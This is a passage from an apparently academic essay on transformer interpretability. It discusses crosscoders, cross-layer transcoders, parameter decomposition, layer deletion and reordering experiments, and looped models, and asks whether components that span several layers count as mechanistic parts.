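Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to reduce the squared difference between ĥ(l) and h(l), summed over the layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive on any one token. In this method, a part is a feature with its own direction in each layer. Activity in two layers counts as the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs, even if the directions differ. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues required the direction to stay the same across layers.

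Treating a feature as spread over several layers can simplify a description considerably. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that combine over a couple of layers into a third, after which all three persist. Separate autoencoders for each layer would produce 13 features, counting each one again in every layer where it appears, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three.

A crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model did substantially better on the training objective than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, which suggests that the layers share considerable structure. However, with large amounts of training compute, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same score. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many remained substantial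 across most of the model. Even where features stayed strong, their directions tended to change from layer to layer, so the residual stream can't simply have been carrying one unchanging vector forward.

Cross-layer superposition would make a feature grow gradually across layers, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that a feature might also arise in one layer and be amplified in the next. A crosscoder could describe both French-city networks with a single feature whose strength is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after the four layers, because the totals it records are the same in both networks when nobody intervenes.

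Crosscoder features may be less spread across layers than they appear. *fmxcoders* reports that although the output directions of standard crosscoder features have similar strengths across layers, only one or two layers on average effectively drive each feature's activation. A feature can therefore help reconstruct many layers while drawing on information from only a few. The paper does not reject the idea of features that span layers, since it proposes a modified crosscoder to find them.

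### Replacing the MLPs

Crosscoders of this kind describe what the layers contain. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to describe what the layers *do*, so they used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

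m̂(l) = D(1→l)·f(1) + D(2→l)·f(2) + … + D(l→l)·f(l)

where f(k) lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→l) holds the vectors those features add at layer l. Training reduces the squared error in the predicted outputs, again with a penalty on active features. A part is now a feature with one place of input and many possible places of output. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had the following results:

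| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with these features, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. The rate was this low partly because they had left out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80 percent confident, and partly because small errors in each layer accumulate. To study a single prompt, they add each layer's error back as a constant and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the two models' outputs match exactly. They then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer.

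Fixing the attention patterns hides some of the mechanism. When a model completes a repeated phrase, the graph shows which earlier token it copied but not how the induction head found that token, a step that takes two layers.

For the MLPs, cross-layer transcoders often give much shorter graphs than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders give a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduces these to features that read at layer 1, and the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model might represent the same thing in several layers. The residual stream vector tends to grow from layer to layer, and the model rescales it before using it, so an early signal fades unless later layers amplify it.

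But the separate transcoders also show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features reinforcing each other. The shorter cross-layer graph leaves out these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

### Did the replacement create the part?

The Copenhagen example raises the worry that a spread-out component may belong to the replacement model and not to the original. The French-city networks show how this could happen. A single transcoder feature that reads before the first of the four layers and adds 0.25 at each layer reproduces either network without error. The feature describes the independent network fairly, but it misrepresents the chained network's three relays as direct effects of the input.

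*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates such a mistake in a small network that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same. Widely used penalties on active features can encourage this, since the one-step circuits may need fewer active features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

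Better reconstruction would not resolve this concern. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports recovering 82 to 89 percent of the original performance of ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, which is impressive for a method that has to approximate a whole model. But the feature in the chained network would score 100 percent and still be wrong about how the layers interact.

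Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs against the original 18-layer model by disabling features in it and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had predicted. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. They also perturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools.

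The correlation is good evidence that many of the features correspond to something the original model uses. It is weaker evidence that a feature with outputs in several layers is one component. When they intervene, the researchers calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold the MLPs at those values. If layer 3's contribution depends partly on layer 2's, changing both while letting the model run normally would count some of the effect twice. Holding the outputs fixed prevents this, but it also hides whether layer 3 depends on layer 2.

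If a researcher used this method to cancel the feature in all four French-city layers, the total would be 0 in both networks. It is more informative to cancel only the first layer's addition and let the others respond. The transcoder predicts a total of 0.75, which is right for the independent network, but the chained network would give 0. So researchers can resolve the worry with interventions if they test the layers inside a supposed component separately as well as together.

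### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a replacement model by dividing up the original network's weights. Its first version, the attribution-based method of 2025, looked for components that could each extend through every layer. This was very expensive, because each component needed as many numbers as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces. Such a piece measures how far its input points in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another:

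output = u × (v · x)

Here x is the input, v is the direction the piece reads, and u is the direction it writes. Researchers can then group pieces from different matrices into larger components when the pieces tend to be active together. In small networks built to have known mechanisms, these methods have recovered mechanisms that did not match single neurons, heads or layers.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the pieces to add up to the original weights while using as few as possible on any token. The remaining pieces had to be dispensable in any combination, including those an adversarial search chose to do the most damage. An auxiliary network learned to predict which pieces each token needed.

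The method allowed for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. With all of them active, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones active, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how Bushnaq and colleagues decided which pieces were important. The original model had reached that range after roughly 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the decomposition loses a good deal of performance. A longer adversarial search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruined the output.

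These pieces depend less on the tool used to find them than transcoder features do. Any selection of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights, so the method can't introduce a kind of calculation the architecture doesn't allow. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the room for pieces from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders produced more features whenever they had room for more.

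However, each piece still belongs to one matrix in one layer. To get components that span layers, Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces by looking for the shortest description of which ones matter on which tokens. Merging two pieces shortens the list of components but means describing both whenever either is important. A setting called α determines how much the second cost counts. For two equally common pieces, merging is worthwhile if

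α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where p is the probability that one is important when the other is, and k is the number of components. With k at 10,000, an α of 1 would merge pieces that coincide more than about 13 percent of the time, whereas an α of 10 would require about 60 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune this setting carefully, because they found the pieces fairly easy to interpret without grouping them. The grouping also considers only pieces that matter at the same token, so it could miss the connection between the two parts of a mechanism that compares one token with another.

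Some groups did cross layers. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. One component involved in this prediction has one piece in layer 1 and two in layer 2, all in the matrices that determine what information attention copies. All three pieces matter mainly on left angle brackets. This is probably the clearest example of a component found in a language model's weights that spans more than one layer.

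Both layers are important for the prediction. Removing the selected output pieces of layer 1's attention at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, and doing the same in layer 2 lowered it to 0.02. After the second removal, the model still predicted a closing bracket, but often the wrong kind. The layers also depend on each other to some extent, because layer 1's output helps layer 2 look for an opening bracket. But these experiments removed everything selected from a layer's attention output, rather than the three pieces in the group, so they don't show that the group works as a unit.

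The experiments show why it is useful to intervene on the full network. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces selected for predicting ">" and then removed layer 1's attention output, the probability of ">" stayed at almost 1. That test alone would suggest that layer 1 is unnecessary.

Pieces were spread across heads much more often than across layers. Most attention pieces had weights in all six heads of their layer. One such piece in layer 1 helps several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing it greatly reduced their attention to those tokens.

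Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to much larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. They trained the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, and tied each piece to a feature in the model's activations. In the main comparison, they decomposed one matrix per model. On Gemma-2-2B, an AI judge was shown four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and it picked out the odd one 62 percent of the time. For pieces found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 20 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

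Cao and colleagues build a circuit from several components and don't look for a single component that spans layers. They link two pieces in different layers by measuring how often they are active together and how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. In the circuit that GPT-2 uses to find a name, this method links pieces of heads in layers 3 and 5 to a head in layer 8.

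### Does a scattered part count as a part?

Philosophers were debating scattered parts well before researchers began studying the internals of transformers. In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that when psychologists divide a capacity into functions, such as storing memories and searching through them, they are sketching a mechanism. In their view, the explanation is complete only when someone has identified the structures that perform those functions, and facts about the structures limit which divisions are acceptable. Williams and colleagues recommend using sketches in a similar way for neural networks, treating patterns in a model's errors as clues to which mechanisms to look for.

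Daniel Weiskopf argued, also in 2011, that a psychological model can explain a capacity even if its parts don't correspond to any that a neuroscientist would recognise. One cognitive component might be spread over many brain structures, each of which also does other work. Catherine Stinson argued in 2016 that psychological and neural divisions often cut across each other, so adding neural detail to a psychological model won't necessarily turn it into a description of a neural mechanism.

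The two sides are closer than they seem, because Piccinini and Craver did not require a structural part to be compact or to have only one function. Craver's example of the synapse includes pieces of two cells. The real difficulty is that requiring structures excludes nothing if any scattered collection can be one. For every function, we could call whatever contributes to it the part.

We can make the demand more concrete in neural networks. In the independent French-city network, we can identify each layer's addition without knowing what the later unit does with it. We can also cancel all four additions, add 1 to the stream just before the unit reads it, and check whether the unit fires as usual. If it does, the four layers affect the unit only through their total, which is a good reason to count them as one component. A collection of parts grouped only because they are active on the same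 inputs could easily fail this test.

By this standard, Piccinini and Craver can accept a part that lies in several layers, and Weiskopf and Stinson are right that it needn't match any unit in the network's design. The bracket component is promising but still needs such a test. The chain of Copenhagen features could count as a single component in identifying the country. But if those features exchange signals with the Denmark features along the way, replacing the chain with one signal at the end would change what the Denmark features do.

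## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or reused?

If one component can be spread over several layers, a single layer may have no distinct role. Researchers have tested this by deleting layers from trained networks, reordering them and replacing some with copies of others, usually without retraining. Many of the networks kept working fairly well.

### Deleting layers from image classifiers

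The experiments began with residual networks, which are image classifiers whose layers add to a running total, as a transformer's layers do. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared a residual network of 110 layers, or 54 modules, with VGG, a 15-layer network in which each layer's output replaces its input. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. Deleting one module from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few modules that reduce the image's resolution, where accuracy fell modestly. Errors rose gradually as the researchers deleted or shuffled more modules.

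Veit and colleagues explain this by writing the network out in full. With two modules, f1 and f2, and an input x, the output is

y = x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x))

In a residual network with two modules, a signal can pass through both modules, either one or neither, which makes four paths. A network with n modules has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a module removes half of them. VGG has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it. After ten modules were deleted from a residual network with 54, 2⁴⁴ paths remained, about a thousandth of the original number, and the network misclassified only about a fifth of the images.

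They conclude that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a set of smaller networks whose outputs are averaged. This goes a little too far. The second module receives x + f1(x) as a single sum, and unless the module is linear, we can't divide its output into a separate contribution from each path. The gradual decline is good evidence that the modules depend only weakly on one another, but it doesn't show that the network contains trillions of separate networks.

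### Deleting and shuffling layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) appears to be the first paper to repeat the layer deletions on a transformer. It found that only the first layer was crucial.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions, so the evidence that the last layer must stay in place is weaker.

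Swapping two adjacent layers is a mild test of whether layer order matters, because it changes the relative order of only that pair. If a previous-token head is in layer 2 and the induction head that depends on it is in layer 6, no single swap of adjacent layers can reverse their order.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made much larger changes. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line who add strokes to the same canvas. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and in the 24-layer BERT-Large, they left some layers at each end alone and altered all the layers in between. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

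- replacing every middle layer with a copy of the central one
- skipping the middle layers
- running them side by side on the same input and averaging their outputs
- running them in reverse order
- running them in random order, or side by side three times over

When copies of the central layer replaced the other middle layers, performance quickly fell to chance. This was even worse than skipping those layers, because the repeated layer pushed the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent information in the same way but do different things with it, which they call "uniformity (but not redundancy)".

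Scores fell most on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and ARC, a set of science questions. They fell more slowly on tests of common sense. In one example, a model with some of its layers running in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 42 × 3 as 142. Layer order seems to matter more for calculation than for recognising what kind of answer fits. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

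Running layers side by side and averaging their outputs worked better when the step was repeated, and the best number of repeats was roughly proportional to the number of layers involved. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. A simpler explanation may be that repeating the step makes up for the averaging. Each layer outputs the incoming stream plus its own contribution, so averaging the outputs of ten layers adds only a tenth of each contribution.

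### Stages of inference

Because the first and last layers reacted so differently from the middle ones, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages. They looked for signs of these in models from five families:

- Detokenization: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in layer 2 of a Pythia model gathers the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments".
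- Feature engineering: the next layers work out what the words mean in context. Probes for whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences improve up to the middle layers and then get worse.
- Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, the layers turn these features into candidates for the next token. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and are most common about 85 percent of the way through.
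- Residual sharpening: the last layers remove what is no longer useful. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into a prediction. These predictions are very uncertain in the first half of a model, even where probes can already decode a word's meaning. The predictions become steadily more certain after that.

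Another experiment examined "ensembling", the combining of signals from several neurons into one prediction. It used probes to predict, from the activations of 32 neurons, whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes using groups of neurons did better than those using single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself. This shows that the information is spread over many neurons, but the model may not combine their activations the way the probes did.

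Most of this evidence is correlational, and the boundaries between stages are gradual. The paper's conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes the scheme as "a hypothesis". A study of five models, summarised in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), provides some independent support for a change around the middle. The middle layers' activations had the most independent directions, as in the comparison with brain recordings. This peak was missing in untrained models and on random text, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone.

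*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) adds that the early predictions are mostly common tokens, used as statistical guesses until later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. Predictions of grammatical words settle in early layers, while those of recalled facts and the results of reasoning settle later.

The stages follow one another, as layers do, so none is at a higher level than another. But if the stages are real, they add a level between the whole prediction and the layers that contribute to it.

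### How much do later layers build on earlier ones?

A layer may affect a model's prediction while having little effect on later layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions and the prediction changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but changed the prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. Skipping second-half layers only for the earlier part of a text barely changed predictions for the rest of it, except for a few layers at the very end of the model.

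Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of a model's layers mostly makes separate adjustments to the current prediction. They found no sign that models use more layers for harder mathematics or for questions that need more steps of reasoning. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from those of one with 1.5 billion. Each layer of the smaller model best matched the layer at the same relative position in the larger one. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers, but doesn't establish it, because one set of activations can predict another even if the two models calculate them differently.

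This result is compatible with the finding that models use later layers for reasoning, because the two studies measure different things. A prediction can settle late even if the late layers don't build on one another. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models of different sizes, with different training and on different tasks, all underuse some of their depth.

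*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) calculates an effective depth from how similar the stream is at different layers. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, this is less than 5 percent of the number of layers, which would be fewer than two layers in a 32-layer model. The paper warns against concluding that such a model uses only a few layers. Deletion experiments don't support that conclusion either. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), researchers could remove any one of 21 layers from the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B with little loss, but this doesn't show that all 21 could be removed together.

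### Are the middle layers an aggregate?

Wimsatt's tests for an aggregate are useful here, although he devised them without neural networks in mind and applying them to layers is an extension of his idea. Craver gives the circulatory system as an example of something that fails them, because randomly swapping its parts would stop it from working. Most of the tests have a rough equivalent among the experiments on layers:

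| Test | Closest experiment | Result for layers away from the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the parts | Swap or shuffle layers | Little loss from one swap, gradual loss from shuffling |
| Exchange parts for others of the same sort | Put a copy of one layer in place of another | One copy may do little harm, but many copies are ruinous |
| Remove parts | Delete layers | One deletion is often cheap, but several cost more than their sum |
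| See whether parts help or hinder one another | Skip a layer and measure what later layers add | Strong dependence in the first half, weak in the second |

Dividing the whole and putting it back together has no obvious equivalent.

Different tests can give different results for the same layers. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared copying one layer over another with swapping the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying a neighbour's weights barely changed the predictions for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs. In Qwen3-8B, by the same measure, copying changed the predictions much more for every pair. Swapping was less disruptive than copying in every model tested, which makes sense because both layers still run.

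Garcia found that deleting three layers together from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium harmed it more than their separate effects combined. Deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text, by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent respectively. Perplexity is an exponential of the average prediction error, so if the layers' effects on that error were independent, the increases would compound to 18.0 percent. Deleting all three raised perplexity by 22.3 percent. Garcia suggests that each deletion disturbs the input of later layers and so makes the next deletion more harmful. Self-repair could also contribute, if the remaining layers can make up for one missing layer more easily than for three.

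Garcia also argues, mistakenly, that if two layers can trade places with little effect, each must contribute almost independently of the other. Suppose one layer doubles a number and another triples it. Starting from 1, either order gives 6. On its own, the first layer would add 1 and the second would add 2, so if they contributed independently, the total would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

A small loss from deletion isn't enough to make something an aggregate either, since removing a part that does almost nothing also causes little loss. The best evidence for an aggregate comes from the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where the layers matter for the prediction but hardly affect one another. Even these layers resemble items on a shopping bill more than interchangeable grains of sand. Reordering the items doesn't change the total, but replacing them all with copies of the middle one does.

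The middle layers are therefore fairly close to the aggregate end of Craver's spectrum when the model predicts ordinary text, and further from it when the model does arithmetic. The first layer behaves like an organised part in both tasks, because nearly everything later in the network depends on its output. It is less certain whether the last layers do.

The answer also depends on how we divide the network, as Wimsatt would expect. Csordás and colleagues found some pairs of layers, often far apart, where the later layer depends strongly on the earlier one. They suggest that these layers contain mechanisms similar to induction heads. A stack of layers can therefore look much like a sum even when particular heads within it form organised mechanisms.

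### Using the same layer many times

Repeating a layer was the most harmful change Sun and colleagues made, but nobody had trained their models to work that way. A 2019 design, the Universal Transformer, applies the same weights repeatedly during training as well. In recent looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, a block of several layers runs again and again. *LoopCD* (2026) gives two ways to count the layers of such a model. If p layers run before the loop, k layers are in it, l layers run after it and the loop makes d passes, then

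layers counted by weights = p + k + l

layers counted by steps = p + kd + l

Huginn, a 2025 model, has two layers before a loop, four inside it and two after it. It normally runs the loop 32 times, so it has 8 layers if each is counted once and 132 if each is counted every time it runs.

The number of layer applications in a model's forward pass may not be fixed. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an ordinary 16-layer model by looping its middle four layers, and varies the number of loop passes during training. With the same weights, the converted model applies 28 layers in sequence when it makes four passes through the loop, and 140 when it makes 32.

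Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined what the layers do on each pass in four models, including Huginn. In three of them, the residual stream soon settled into a cycle in which each layer in the loop changed the stream, but a full pass returned it to where it had been. Each layer also distributed its attention in much the same way on every pass. In the fourth model, Ouro, the stream kept drifting, and the layers' behaviour also drifted when the model made more passes than in training.

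A single number can illustrate the difference. Suppose each pass replaces s with

ρ × s + 3

where the 3 stands for the original input, which some looped models take in again on every pass. If ρ is 0.25 and s starts at 0, it becomes 3, then 3.75, then about 3.94, and approaches 4. If ρ is 1, it becomes 3, 6, 9 and so on without limit. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed in a setting like ρ, with at most 16 passes, and then ran them for up to 128. At 0.25 the layers kept their usual behaviour. At 1 their behaviour drifted, and the predictions got worse beyond the range used in training. Because only this setting changed, the experiment is good evidence that a layer's role stays stable because the stream settles.

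The proposed stages of inference also appear in some looped models. In a Llama model converted to a loop, the layers before the loop carry out the early stages, the loop repeats the middle stages, and the layers after it carry out the final stages. Ouro has no layers outside its loop and goes through all the stages on every pass. Early layers in its later passes undo some of the previous pass's work on predicting the next token. Huginn's pattern matches no known ordinary transformer, so the sequence is not universal. The comparison rests mainly on how widely each layer spreads its attention, which is narrower evidence than Lad and colleagues used.

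Reusing layers may help a model to use its depth, although the results are mixed. Csordás and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and MoEUT, a kind of Universal Transformer that reuses layers, on mathematics. MoEUT used more of its depth. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63 percent and the ordinary transformer 48 percent when both had been trained to predict only the answers. When they had also been trained to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 36 percent and the ordinary transformer 41 percent.

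### Layers as entities and layers as activities

Huginn's two counts differ because "layer" can mean either an entity or an activity, the two components of a mechanism. The entity is the layer with its fixed weights, and the activity is one application of that layer to the stream. An ordinary transformer applies each layer once in a forward pass, so the counts agree and the ambiguity is harmless. But even an ordinary transformer runs all its layers again for each new token it generates.

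Huginn's loop fits the remark by Craver and colleagues that one component can act at several stages, as the heart does. The loop's four entities carry out 128 activities.

The order of processing holds between individual runs of the layers. In the first pass, layer 4 of the loop runs after layer 3, but layer 3 runs again after layer 4 in the second pass, so neither layer is simply upstream of the other. Processing order therefore can't define levels, because layer 3 would be both above and below layer 4, and above itself. Mechanistic levels depend on what is part of what. Each run of a layer is part of a pass, each pass is part of the loop's activity, and the loop's activity is part of producing the answer. Doubling the number of passes doubles the number of layer runs in the loop but adds no level.

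The ambiguity also affects deletion, because a researcher could remove a layer of a looped model from every pass or from only one. In the example with ρ at 0.25, suppose s has settled at 4. Skipping a pass leaves it at 4. Resetting it to 0 partway through also has little effect on the final value if enough passes remain, because s climbs back towards 4. But removing the 3 from every pass makes s shrink towards 0. Similarly, once a stable looped model's stream has settled, skipping a whole pass should barely change the answer, but removing one layer from every pass could change it completely.

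In a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, a pass that makes no difference to the answer is not a component in producing it by Craver's definition. The layers that run in that pass can still be components because of what they did in earlier passes. A deletion experiment on such a model therefore has to specify whether it tests a layer or a single run of that layer.
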